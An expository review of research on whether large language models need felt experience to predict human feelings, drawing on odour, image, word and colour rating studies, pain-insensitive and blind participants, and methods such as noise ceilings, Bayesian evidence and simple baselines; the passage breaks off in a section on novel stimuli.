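# Tests for whether predicting feelings requires having had them

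## What the tests must separate, and what would count as evidence

Affect prediction means estimating how a person will feel about something, usually as a number on a rating scale. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do this rather well for words, pictures and even smells, though they learned mostly from text and have never smelled anything. Their accuracy might depend on *experiential knowledge*, which is knowledge of how something feels gained by experiencing it, or it might need only *description fluency*, the ability to predict feelings from patterns in what people have said and written. Experiments to distinguish these explanations use people who lack an experience (colour, for someone born blind), stimuli that no text describes, feelings that people seldom put into words, and pairs of models in which only one receives the actual picture or sound.

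Smell is a simple case. Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, gave 21 model configurations the names of two molecules and asked which one people would find more pleasant, and how pleasant each would be from 0 to 100. One pair was 2-hydroxybenzaldehyde and ethyl hexanoate. Human volunteers rated them 29.7 and 79.2 on average, so people mostly dislike 2-hydroxybenzaldehyde. OpenAI's o3, which had never smelled either molecule, answered 35 and 85, correctly predicting both the order and the dislike. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro also picked ethyl hexanoate, but they rated the disliked molecule 55 and 65, which would make it mildly pleasant. Over 175 such pairs, the configurations chose correctly 70 to 75 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent.

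The quantity in that test is *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant something feels. Psychologists usually pair it with *arousal*, how exciting or calming something feels. A funeral and a charging dog are both unpleasant, but only the dog makes the heart race. Both terms describe what a person feels, which can differ from the emotion a stimulus expresses. *Beyond the words*, a study of how readers judge poems, explicitly makes this distinction and asks readers what they felt, because a reader can recognise sadness in a poem without becoming sad.

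The obvious way for o3 to have got there without a nose is *testimony*, other people's reports of how something was or felt. Chemistry and medicine contain many such reports. *State and Trait Olfactory Markers of Major Depression*, a clinical study, lists isovaleric acid as the odour of sweat and butyric acid as the odour of old cheese, and classes both as unpleasant. Anyone who reads that can predict that a stranger will grimace at butyric acid. People also largely agree about smells. In *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026) had 394 people rate eleven smells. Hadza in Tanzania, Dani in Papua, Pakistanis near Lahore and Scots in Stirling put the smells in much the same order, although their absolute ratings differed. *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception* covered 909 people in 16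 regions, and region accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how they described smells. A predictor that has learned from the written opinions of one large group can therefore rank smells tolerably well for another.

Makri and colleagues found a further sign that the models relied on words. They asked every question twice, once with the compound's name and once with its SMILES string, which represents a molecule's structure as a line of text. All 21 configurations scored better overall with names, by about 7 percentage points on average. Both versions identified the structure, and the SMILES string did so more explicitly, but the names also linked the compounds to what people have written about them.

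### High agreement with human ratings

In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma2-9B, Llama3-8B and Solar 10.7B) rating tasks that psychologists had earlier given to people. The models rated words from ANEW and pictures from OASIS and NAPS. All three are *rating norms*, which are published average human ratings for many items. Each model did each task twenty times with some randomness switched on, as if it were twenty participants, and the team compared the average ratings with the human ones.

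GPT-4o's ratings of the ANEW words correlated with human ratings at 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the OASIS pictures, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.81. For happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust, they ranged from 0.89 to 0.93. But for every dataset and scale, the twenty runs of a model differed from one another less than twenty people would.

Models newer than GPT-4o do at least as well on valence. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models that accept images. The best performer on rating scales, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.97 for positive feeling on a set of AI-generated pictures. For words, the method is routine enough that *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) released machine-made ratings of 126,397 English words and 63,680 phrases to help researchers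 choose stimuli. Much of the information needed for such ratings seems to be available from text alone. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) compared a range of models with human norms for seven features of words, and valence and arousal were among those with better agreement.

None of these results can distinguish experiential knowledge from description fluency, because we would expect them from either. A predictor with feelings should rate *funeral* as unpleasant, and so should one that has learned only from sentences about funerals. ANEW dates from 1999 and the picture norms from 2014 and 2017, so the published ratings could have been in the models' training data. GPT-4o also received the images themselves, so the OASIS result doesn't test what text alone can do.

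The prediction target also matters, because an average over dozens of raters removes what is peculiar to each person's reaction and keeps the shared part, which is what a culture writes down. Language also directly affects the ratings. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people found the same odorant more or less pleasant depending on its verbal label. When words influence the raters' own feelings, a predictor that works only with words has an advantage.

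### Three meanings of "experience"

Arguments about whether prediction needs experience often go wrong because the word covers three separate things.

The tests must separate sensory access, past encounters and felt reactions. *Sensory access* means receiving the stimulus itself, such as the pixels of a photograph or the waveform of a song, instead of words about it. A past encounter means having met this thing or something like it before. A felt reaction is the pleasure, disgust or other feeling it causes. These do not always occur together. A cook with a blocked nose has no sensory access to the smell of today's soup but has smelled many soups before. Someone hearing a new song has sensory access without a past encounter, and may feel little. A camera that checks fruit on a conveyor belt receives images of the bruises but presumably feels nothing about them. Experiential knowledge in the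 full sense requires both a past encounter and a felt reaction to it.

Most experiments with machines manipulate sensory access but not felt reactions. In a typical study, *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected millions of similarity judgments about 2,180 emotional videos from two models. Llama-3.1, a *text-only model* (trained on text and given only text), worked from written captions. Qwen2-VL, a *multimodal model* (also trained on images or video), worked from the videos. If Qwen2-VL does better, that is evidence that seeing the videos helps, though its training on many pictures may also contribute. It is not evidence about whether feeling helps, because the experiment did not vary whether the models had feelings. Du and colleagues themselves attribute the models' skill with emotion to the statistical regularities of human expression, not to phenomenal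 experience.

Needing sensory access to predict feelings is different from needing to have had those feelings. The two are easy to confuse because in people sensing and feeling nearly always occur together. Someone who sees a snarling dog also feels afraid. Machines can have sensory access without feeling, and image networks that nobody thinks have feelings already predict a good part of how people react to pictures.

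### How the predictions are scored

Nearly all of this research reports a Pearson correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely the predicted and human ratings follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Its square, *r*², is the share of the variation in human ratings that a straight-line rule based on the predictions accounts for. A correlation of 0.80 therefore corresponds to 64 percent of the variation.

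Correlation doesn't measure constant errors: adding 20 points to every prediction does not change *r*. In the tests by Nowicki and colleagues, Qwen-VL-2.5-72B and Gemma-3 27B both reached a correlation of 0.84 for valence on IAPS, a long-established picture set, but Qwen's ratings missed the human average by 1.17 points on a nine-point scale and Gemma's by 0.79. A study of whether a model can tell how much people dislike something should report the size of the errors too.

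Nor is 1 a fair maximum. Human raters disagree, and the average of fifty people shifts a little if another fifty do the rating. The *noise ceiling* is the best score any predictor could reach given that disagreement. To estimate it, researchers split the raters at random into two halves, average each half, and correlate the averages. Half as many raters means noisier averages, so they adjust the result upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula:

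reliability = 2 × (half-sample correlation) / (1 + half-sample correlation)

*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) applies the method to brain responses to street scenes and obtains a reliability of 0.732 from a half-sample correlation of 0.578.

The calculation assumes that every measurement is one shared signal plus independent random noise, an assumption that *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) states for brain recordings. Applied to ratings, this means treating every departure from the shared reaction as noise. If half the raters love the smell of coriander and half think it smells of soap, the method counts this real difference in feeling as error.

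What remains after the noise is out is *explainable variance*, the share of the differences in ratings that is consistent across people and so open to prediction. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, score their predictors by the portion of it that they capture:

explainable variance explained = *r*² / reliability²

If a predictor's correlation is 0.80 and the reliability is 0.90, the squares are 0.64 and 0.81. The predictor has then captured about 79 percent (0.64/0.81) of the variance that could be predicted.

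*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) explains that, in classical test theory, the highest correlation a perfect predictor can reach is the *square root* of the reliability. Squaring that ceiling makes the denominator the reliability itself, so the same example gives 0.64/0.90, or 71 percent. Conwell and colleagues instead measure a model against a second panel of human raters, whose ratings are also noisy. A noiseless predictor could predict the ratings better than that panel does and score 111 percent in this example. The choice of denominator hardly matters when raters agree closely. At a reliability of 0.992, which Conwell and colleagues report for valence on OASIS, a correlation of 0.80 gives 65 percent either way. At 0.862, their figure for beauty ratings of another picture set, it gives 86 percent by their formula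 and 74 percent by the classical one.

Other studies skip the squaring. Nowicki and colleagues divide *r* by the reliability, so Gemini 3 Flash's correlation of 0.58 for arousal on IAPS, against a human figure of 0.85, comes out as 68 percent of the ceiling. Conwell and colleagues' formula gives 47 percent for the same two numbers, so anyone comparing percentages between papers has to check which formula produced them. By either formula, the model did worse on arousal than on valence, where its correlation on the same pictures was 0.87 against a human figure of 0.97.

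### When a result is evidence

A good score is evidence of experiential knowledge only to the extent that we would *not* expect it from fluency alone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new data, makes this exact. In its odds form:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result with experiential knowledge) / (probability of the result with fluency only)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has experiential knowledge, and the model then passes a test on common English words. A model with experiential knowledge would pass with probability 0.8, and a merely fluent one with probability 0.6, because so much text covers common words. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.33, so the result is weak evidence and raises the person's estimate only from 50 to 57 percent.

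If the test is changed so that fluency alone would bring success only one time in ten, the model with experiential knowledge still passes with probability 0.8. The ratio of the two probabilities is now 8, and the same success moves belief to 89 percent. The evidence is stronger because the test became harder for the rival explanation. Lowering both probabilities by the same factor would have left the ratio unchanged.

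This is why researchers in this field use unusual stimuli. They invent *pseudowords*, pronounceable strings with no established meaning, and look for experiences that people seldom describe, because fluency might not be enough in those cases, though that has to be tested. If a fluent model can get a pseudoword right from its resemblance to real words, the 0.1 in the example rises back towards 0.6 and the test becomes weak evidence.

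If we distinguish sensory access from felt reactions, there are three hypotheses to consider. The table lists the results we would expect under each, assuming that none of the models tested feels anything.

| Hypothesis | Stimuli that no text describes | Experiences rarely put into words | Adding the picture or sound itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency suffices | A text-only model keeps most of its accuracy, by analogy with things people have described | A modest loss at most, since indirect descriptions fill the gaps | Little gain over a full written description |
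| Sensory access is needed | A text-only model falls towards the level of a crude rule; a model that receives the stimulus does not | A large loss for text-only models, smaller for models with the relevant input | A clear gain that no written description matches |
| Felt experience is needed | All models fall well short of people who have had the feeling | All models fall short, with or without sensory input | Perhaps some gain, but a gap below the noise ceiling remains |

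In both of the lower two rows, a text-only model does badly. Only tests on a model that receives the stimulus can distinguish them, and the result then depends on whether a gap remains, which is hard to establish because a gap can have many causes. If the assumption above the table is false and a multimodal model does feel something, its success would also fit the bottom row. That possibility is one reason some people hold that behaviour can never decide the matter.

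### Why success and failure weigh differently

If a system succeeds at a task while certainly lacking some capacity, the task does not require that capacity. For example, if a text-only model that has not seen the answers predicts reactions to a set of pictures up to the noise ceiling, then predicting those reactions does not require sensory access. One such case is enough, however the model made its predictions. A failure is weaker evidence because it shows only that this system did not succeed with this prompt, and a different prompt or system might.

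A model may predict a feeling poorly for reasons other than never having had it, as results from Nowicki and colleagues illustrate. How surprising people find a picture was among the hardest things for models to predict. On the NAPS pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with human surprise ratings, and Gemini 3 Flash's had a correlation of 0.82. No one supposes that the newer model had become capable of surprise. Nowicki and colleagues cannot tell whether the improvement came from its step-by-step reasoning, its scale or its newer training data.

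Models also fail for reasons unrelated to any kind of knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6's safety filter refused questions from Makri and colleagues about whether certain hazardous compounds, including nerve agents, have an odour. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88 of the pictures that Nowicki and colleagues submitted, probably including many of the most intense ones. Scoring refusals as wrong answers mixes the effects of safety policy into a measure of knowledge, while dropping the refused items, as Nowicki and colleagues did for the older models, leaves a milder test set.

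By Bayes' rule, such accidents weaken the evidence from failures but not from successes, provided they happen equally often whatever the model knows. In the harder invented test, the success probabilities were 0.8 and 0.1. If nothing ever goes wrong, a failure lowers belief from 50 percent to 18. If three tests in ten break for some irrelevant reason, the success probabilities drop to 0.56 and 0.07. Their ratio is still 8, so a success still raises belief to 89 percent. But the failure probabilities are now 0.44 and 0.93, so a failure lowers belief only to 32 percent.

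The pattern of a model's mistakes can also be informative. In another question from Makri and colleagues, models had to say which of two molecules smells stronger, hexan-2-one or pyrazine. People rated hexan-2-one 72.4 for intensity and pyrazine 20.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and o3 all chose pyrazine, rating it 95, 70 and 85 respectively. The same large error in three models from two companies suggests a common source in their training text. Several of pyrazine's chemical relatives are notoriously strong-smelling, and a model relying on the shared name could easily infer that pyrazine is too. This is a guess, but it could be tested with other molecules that smell much stronger or weaker than their relatives.

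### Simple baselines

In the invented example, fluency succeeded six times in ten by assumption. A real study has to measure that rate, and the easiest way to begin is with a *simple baseline*, a predictor that has no experience of anything, such as a count of letters or atoms. Whatever accuracy the baseline reaches can be reached without feeling, sensory access or even much reading. *To Words and Beyond* (Clark, Arriaga and colleagues, 2026) follows this practice on a related problem, predicting how memorable sentences are and how long people take to read them. It reports that models further trained on human data do better than simple predictors whose workings anyone can inspect. Without that comparison, the models' correlations with human data would be hard to interpret.

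The right baseline is often a shortcut that the test's designers left open by accident. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained several image networks to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures look to people. Several reached about 80 percent of the noise ceiling, but the VGG networks got their scores mostly by tracking image quality, which tends to go along with authenticity. A study of feelings runs the same risk. If sharp, brightly lit photographs tend to show nicer things, a predictor could do fairly well on valence by measuring brightness.

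A shortcut for predicting how pleasant a chemical smells has been in print since 2011. In *Hedonic Judgments of Chemical Compounds Are Correlated with Molecular Size*, Zarzo (2011) fitted simple equations to five sets of odorous chemicals, using little more than the size of the molecule and whether it contained oxygen, sulfur or an acid group. Larger molecules with oxygen tended to be pleasant, while sulfur compounds and carboxylic acids tended not to be. The equations accounted for 46 to 71 percent of the variation in pleasantness. The best language models in the study by Makri and colleagues had a correlation of about 0.60 with human pleasantness ratings, which corresponds to about 36 percent of the variation. The results are uncomfortably close even after allowing for the comparison's bias towards the equations, which Zarzo fitted to the same molecules he scored them on. For two of the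 five sets, he also had to estimate pleasantness from descriptions of the odour.

The rule "pick the bigger one" also gives the correct answer on the pair that o3 got right. Leaving out hydrogen, 2-hydroxybenzaldehyde has nine atoms and ethyl hexanoate has ten, including two oxygens each. Random guessing would get 50 percent on pairs like these, but the fairer baseline for the models' 70 to 75 percent is the score from counting atoms on the same 175 pairs.

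## People who lack an experience or rely on other people's reports

Counting atoms shows how far a predictor can get with no experience of anything. People who have lacked one particular experience since birth allow a finer comparison. Researchers can put the same questions to people who have felt pain and those who never have, or to sighted people and people born blind. If both groups do equally well, the questions cannot detect the missing experience even in humans, so there is little reason to expect them to detect it in a language model. If the groups differ, the questions pick up something the experience normally supplies, so they are worth trying on models.

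### Judging pain without having felt it

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, never feel physical pain. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) studied how such people judge the pain of others in *Is pain the price of empathy?* According to *Misery and Empathy* (2006), The Neurocritic's blog account of the paper, none of the twelve patients grimaced or withdrew in response to pinpricks, hard pressure, pinching, or temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius.

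The patients and a large control group read descriptions of situations, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt another person. The patients' ratings did not differ from the controls', and the two groups differed little in how readily they saw pain in facial expressions. Both groups also watched video clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder landing on his back and a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar, with no visible or audible reaction from the injured person. The patients rated the pain in these clips significantly lower than the controls did, disagreed more among themselves, and felt weaker unpleasant emotions while watching.

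A plausible explanation is that the questionnaire and the faces gave the patients information they could use without having felt pain. Everyone has heard people talk about dentists' drills, and a face in pain shows the reaction, so the observer only has to recognise it. With the silent clips, the viewer has to judge how much a fall hurts from seeing a body hit the floor, and memories of one's own falls presumably help. If this is right, a language model that rates written painful situations well has passed a test that people who have never felt pain also pass.

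However, the written items also described common events, while the films showed unusual ones, so the gap could come from the medium or from how often people discuss such events. Researchers could separate these explanations by describing the same falls in writing and filming the mosquito bite. The study also had only twelve patients. Even with unlimited controls, a comparison with so few patients has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread), which psychologists call large. The questionnaire could easily have missed a modest deficit.

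Patients with more emotional empathy, meaning a stronger tendency to feel what others feel, saw more pain in both the faces and the clips. Among the controls, empathy and pain ratings were unrelated. Some patients had apparently found a way to judge pain without having felt it, though others may not have. In Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a man named Paul, who has never felt pain, says he struggles to show empathy to people in pain. This is one man's self-report, but it fits the wide spread in the patients' ratings.

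Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron then repeated the comparison in a brain scanner, with thirteen patients and thirteen controls. They were testing the theory, explained in Jarrett's *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain* (2009), that we understand someone else's pain by simulating it on our own pain circuits. If the theory is right, people who have never felt pain should be unable to run the simulation. Participants looked at pictures of injured body parts and pained faces. Their instructions, quoted in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), were to imagine how the person in the picture felt.

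The anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that respond when people are in pain, responded in both groups. Danziger told Science News that the team had expected a huge difference but saw the contrary (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*). The researchers suggest that these regions respond to the emotional significance of an injury, and Jarrett notes that they are also active during grief and social exclusion. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the possibility that the regions respond to anything that grabs attention, or that a brain that grows up without pain develops differently.

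The groups differed in how their brain activity related to other measures. In the patients alone, empathy scores correlated with activity in regions along the brain's midline that help people take another's perspective. Stronger activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex went with more bodily arousal only in the controls. Activity in these supposed pain regions therefore did not distinguish people who had felt pain from those who had not, but its correlation with bodily arousal did. Brain measures, like questionnaires, need to be checked against people who lack the experience.

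### Colour and animals without sight

Colour is a stricter test than pain because no other sense detects it. People born blind cannot tell red from orange by touch or hearing, so they can learn about the difference only from language and from reasoning about what they have heard.

Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, had people rank all 36 pairs of nine colours by similarity. They analysed the rankings with multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that similar ones lie close together. For people with normal vision, the map is Newton's colour circle, which runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and violet back to red.

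Colour-blind people produced the same circle when they ranked the *names* of the colours, but when they ranked the colours themselves, their circle collapsed along the line from red to green. They evidently knew how other people see red and green, and used that knowledge to rank the names. A test in words can therefore miss a gap in perception.

The rankings of people who had never seen anything all fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. Their errors may have been small, judging by a 1978 study by Gloria Marmor that The American Scholar describes. Marmor compared sighted students with students blind from infancy and others who had lost their sight later. The late-blind group is useful because its members had seen colour but no longer could. The students blind from infancy tended to swap similar colours, gold with yellow and purple with violet, and varied more among themselves.

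People can learn much of how colours relate to one another without sight. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. In *How the Blind "See" Colour*, Saysani (2017) used multidimensional scaling to study which ideas of colour people born blind hold. Saysani's later work with colleagues adds to the evidence that blind and sighted adults largely agree on which colours are similar.

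The errors that the early-blind students made would hardly lower an overall correlation. Suppose, to simplify, that nine colours have a correct order along a line, and someone orders them correctly except for swapping two pairs of neighbours. The rank correlation, which compares two orderings on the same −1 to 1 scale as Pearson's *r*, is still 0.97. Researchers who report one correlation for a model could easily overlook mistakes that, in people, are associated with never having seen.

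Many sighted people associate colours with other qualities. They think of red as hot and blue as cold, for example, perhaps in part because they have seen glowing embers. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many people born blind have very similar associations.

*Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* compared how men with and without the condition matched 12 colours to 20 emotion terms. Half the participants were given colour words and half were shown coloured patches. The colour-blind men's answers were very similar to the other men's in both cases. This is puzzling because showing the colours revealed the deficit in Shepard and Cooper's study. The colour-blind men named the patches almost exactly as the other men did, so perhaps they recognised a patch as "red" and then answered from what they knew about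 red. If so, presenting a stimulus is not enough to make people use what they perceive, and the question must also be one they cannot answer from the stimulus's name.

These studies also concern the qualities and emotions that people associate with a colour, not what they feel when they see it. Both a blind person and a text-only model can learn such associations from conversation.

How much blind and sighted people differ in their answers about colour depends heavily on the question. In 2021 Judy Kim and colleagues tested 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people, as Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. According to Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, the blind participants did not always agree that, for example, bananas are yellow. But their explanations of why a banana has its colour, and their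 judgements of how likely two bananas are to share one, matched those of sighted people. Blind people have to be told what colour a banana is, but they can infer that two bananas probably match from knowing that they are the same kind of fruit.

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared what 20 people born blind and two sighted groups, of 20 and 35, knew about how animals look. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about size, height, shape and texture. They agreed least about colour, even though sighted people found colour easiest to put into words. If blind people had memorised descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people work out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

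Description fluency therefore includes inference from similar things as well as recall of sentences about the thing itself. A blind person who has never heard anyone describe a particular animal's skin can still guess that it has fur if they know it is a mammal. Similarly, a text-only model might judge a pseudoword by its resemblance to real words.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes one difference between blind and sighted people in Kim and colleagues' study. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. A big dairy cow outweighs most bears, so the sighted people's answer isn't obviously better. These studies measure agreement with sighted people, which can differ from accuracy about animals. Agreement is the right target for affect prediction, because the goal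 is to predict what people will say they feel, but a predictor can then score lower for not sharing a common mistake.

The same paper describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Asking only "what colour is a lemon?" would have missed this. The equivalent for feelings would be to ask a model for choices that depend on how something feels, as well as for ratings. For example, a researcher could ask it to rate two foods and to predict which one a tired child will leave on the plate.

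### When another person's report beats imagination

People who have had the experience, the standard so far, do not always predict feelings well, even their own. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues had women predict how much they would enjoy a short date with a man. Some saw his profile and photograph, while others learned only how much another woman from their social network had enjoyed a date with him. The second group predicted their own enjoyment more accurately.

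In a second experiment, men and women predicted how they would feel after a peer evaluated them. Knowing how someone else had felt again helped them more than previewing the evaluation. In both experiments, participants mistakenly believed that information about the event would help them more than the other person's report.

These participants had years of dates, compliments and criticism to draw on, yet they predicted their feelings less accurately by imagining the event than by reading one stranger's report of it. So a language model that predicts feelings better than a person does hasn't shown that it has experiential knowledge, since it could do this by relying on testimony. Someone still has to go on the date to report on it, but a different person can use that report to predict the feeling.

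More reports help more, up to a limit. Suppose that any two people's ratings of the same events correlate at ρ, and that a predictor simply averages *k* other people's ratings. Its correlation with the next person's ratings is then:

correlation = ρ × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ))

If ρ is 0.25, a single report gives a correlation of 0.25. Ten reports raise it to 0.44 and a hundred to 0.49, but no number of reports can raise it above 0.50, the square root of ρ, because averaging cannot remove the differences between people. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that everyone resembles everyone else equally, whereas Gilbert and colleagues chose reporters from the participant's own social network. Still, a predictor that only averages reports does quite well without feeling anything. A model trained on thousands of reviews of similar things is in roughly the same position.

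### Descriptions and reactions

Urano and Thompson (2025), in *Selective social influence on aesthetic evaluations via natural language testimony*, compared testimony about a reaction to a thing with a description of the thing. A first group of people wrote two texts about each photograph they saw: a caption describing its visual content, and an evaluation in which they said what it made them think or feel. A separate panel checked that the captions read as captions and the evaluations as evaluations. After this check, 30 photographs remained, each with three captions and three evaluations by the same three writers.

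A second group, 147 people after exclusions, wrote their own evaluations of ten photographs each. Five of the photographs came with a caption or evaluation from the first group, and the other five had no text. Urano and Thompson measured how similar two texts were by using sentence embeddings, lists of numbers from a language model that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They also had GPT-4o-mini separately score how similar the texts were in sentiment and in the details they mentioned.

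People who had read a caption or an evaluation wrote evaluations more similar to that text than people who had seen only the photograph. The average similarity was 0.37 versus 0.32 for captions, and 0.47 versus 0.40 for evaluations. Reading an evaluation also raised the similarity in sentiment from 5.61 to 6.28, as rated by GPT-4o-mini on a scale from 0 to 10.

The more telling comparison used an evaluation that the caption's writer had also produced but its readers never saw. Someone who describes "a wet street at night under a neon sign" may find the scene lonely or thrilling. If the caption revealed which, readers should have moved closer to the writer's evaluation. Urano and Thompson found no significant movement in that direction, whether they compared the texts as a whole, their sentiment or their details. They conclude that captions and evaluations carry different information.

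The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that there is no effect. The readers could also see the photographs, so the captions could add little. And the panel had removed captions that read like opinions, so the result concerns descriptions that were deliberately kept neutral. Most writing mixes description with opinion, as when a restaurant review mentions the cold soup and the ruined evening in the same sentence.

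Tests on models should therefore distinguish text that describes a scene from text that reports a reaction to it. The caption "a terrifying dog" states a feeling that the model would have to infer from "a dog baring its teeth". Experimenters who use machine-written captions in place of pictures should check them for words that report a reaction, because otherwise success may show only that the model can read those words.

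Two people who had read the same evaluation also mentioned more of the same details than people who had read nothing, scoring 3.53 out of 10 for overlap compared with 3.25, but their sentiment was no more similar. The spread of the readers' 1-to-5 ratings did not change either, so rating studies, which make up most of the work on affect prediction, would have missed the effect. Urano and Thompson take the overlap in details as a sign that readers used the writer's reasons to reach their own verdicts instead of copying the writer's, though they allow that readers may have judged first and borrowed the reasons afterwards.

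### How far the human cases apply to models

People who have never felt pain have still felt fear, exhaustion or grief. Science News suggests that the patients may relate the physical pain they see to emotional pain they have felt. If so, their success at recognizing pain in faces shows that people can do this without having felt pain, but not that a predictor could do it without having felt anything. Assuming a text-only model has no feelings, it has no emotional experience to draw on.

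The blindness studies have a similar limit for shape and size. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out that people can learn both through other senses, so a blind person may know the shape of a cat from holding one. No other sense detects colour, so blind people's success with colour is the best human evidence that language can replace a missing sense. Even so, the blind participants learned language among people and objects, and they could draw on their own experience of heat when someone called red a hot colour.

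The largest models have an advantage in text because they train on trillions of words, far more than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime. A blind person may never have heard how large a bear is next to a cow, but the comparison probably appears many times in a model's training data. Models therefore will not necessarily fail where people who lack an experience do. The patients and controls differed on the silent accident clips, but a model given a written account of the skateboarder's fall could draw on injury reports, insurance claims and skateboarders' complaints.

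A design can thus pass the check with humans and still be too easy for a model, so it needs a separate check on how much the model could have read about the items. The human data can still be used to compare errors item by item. If a model underrated the same silent injuries as the pain-insensitive patients did, and agreed with the controls elsewhere, that would be better evidence of a missing experience than a low average score. This comparison would require giving the models and both groups of people the same clips, and scoring the models against each group separately.

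## Predicting reactions to stimuli that no text describes

The surest way to limit how much a model could have read about an item is to use one that nobody has written about. But items can be new in different ways. A famous photograph may have unpublished ratings, and a new story may describe only ordinary things. It helps to distinguish four grades of novelty, because each rules out a different way for a model to get the right answer from text.

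| Grade of novelty | Example | What it rules out | What a text-only model can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar items with unpublished ratings | Common words that a private panel rated last month | Repeating published ratings | Use everything people have written about the items |
| New combinations of familiar elements | A story about an invented student's college applications | Recalling text about that particular item | Combine what it has learned about the parts |
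| Items with no prior description | A pseudoword, or a sound fresh from a synthesiser | Recalling anyone's report of the item | Reason from similar things that people have described |
| A quality unlike anything described | The feeling of a sense that no human has had | Reasoning from similar things | Guess |

The long-published norms that Ogg and colleagues used do not reach even the top row.

### Familiar sensations with new ratings

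In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of stimuli are. The pairs covered pitch, loudness, colour, spoken consonants, taste and timbre (what makes an oboe sound different from a trumpet). The models received only text, such as a tone's frequency or a colour's hex code (the six characters that specify a colour on web pages). Each prompt also included three pairs with their human ratings.

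Marjieh and colleagues took four of the human datasets from older publications. They collected the other two from 55 people for pitch and 64 for consonants, so the models could not have seen these ratings in training. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the new pitch ratings at 0.92 and with the new consonant ratings at 0.57. The human averages had reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.63, and Marjieh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is on a par with people. That conclusion is fair for pitch, but for consonants GPT-4 accounts for only 52 percent of the explainable variance by the classical formula (0.57²/0.63).

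Even when the ratings are new, a model can look up facts about old stimuli. The tones were ordinary musical notes, and tables matching notes to frequencies are common online. Marjieh and colleagues therefore shifted the frequencies by a tenth of a semitone so they no longer matched any note. GPT-4's correlation rose slightly, to 0.95. This makes a lookup table an unlikely explanation, but GPT-4 could still have identified pairs in which one frequency was about twice the other and applied the textbook fact that people hear notes an octave apart as alike. When asked to explain its ratings, it mentioned the octave in 10 of 13 such comparisons.

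For colour, GPT-4 could also be given images of the stimuli. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.84 when it was given hex codes, 0.79 with colour names and 0.77 with images. The correlation was still 0.53 when the prompt replaced each colour with words that people associated with it. The images seemed to add nothing, but they were at a disadvantage because their prompts contained no rated examples and GPT-4 answered each one only once, whereas the text results averaged ten answers. The human colour ratings were also old.

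The study measured similarity rather than feelings, and someone can know that orange is closer to red than to blue without liking or disliking any of them. To test feelings with the same degree of novelty, a researcher could collect private valence ratings of ordinary words or pictures and compare a model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on published norms. Much lower accuracy on the private ratings would suggest that the model's scores on the published norms came partly from memory.

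### New stories from familiar parts

Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, made the test stricter by generating new situations. They took a template from appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event, and had a language model fill in the details. In one story, Amy applies to two colleges, wants to attend only one of them, and believes either that she can influence the decision or that admission is mostly random. Switching her preference, her belief and the outcome gives eight versions of the story. The task is to infer whichever piece the story leaves out, such as her emotion or what she wanted.

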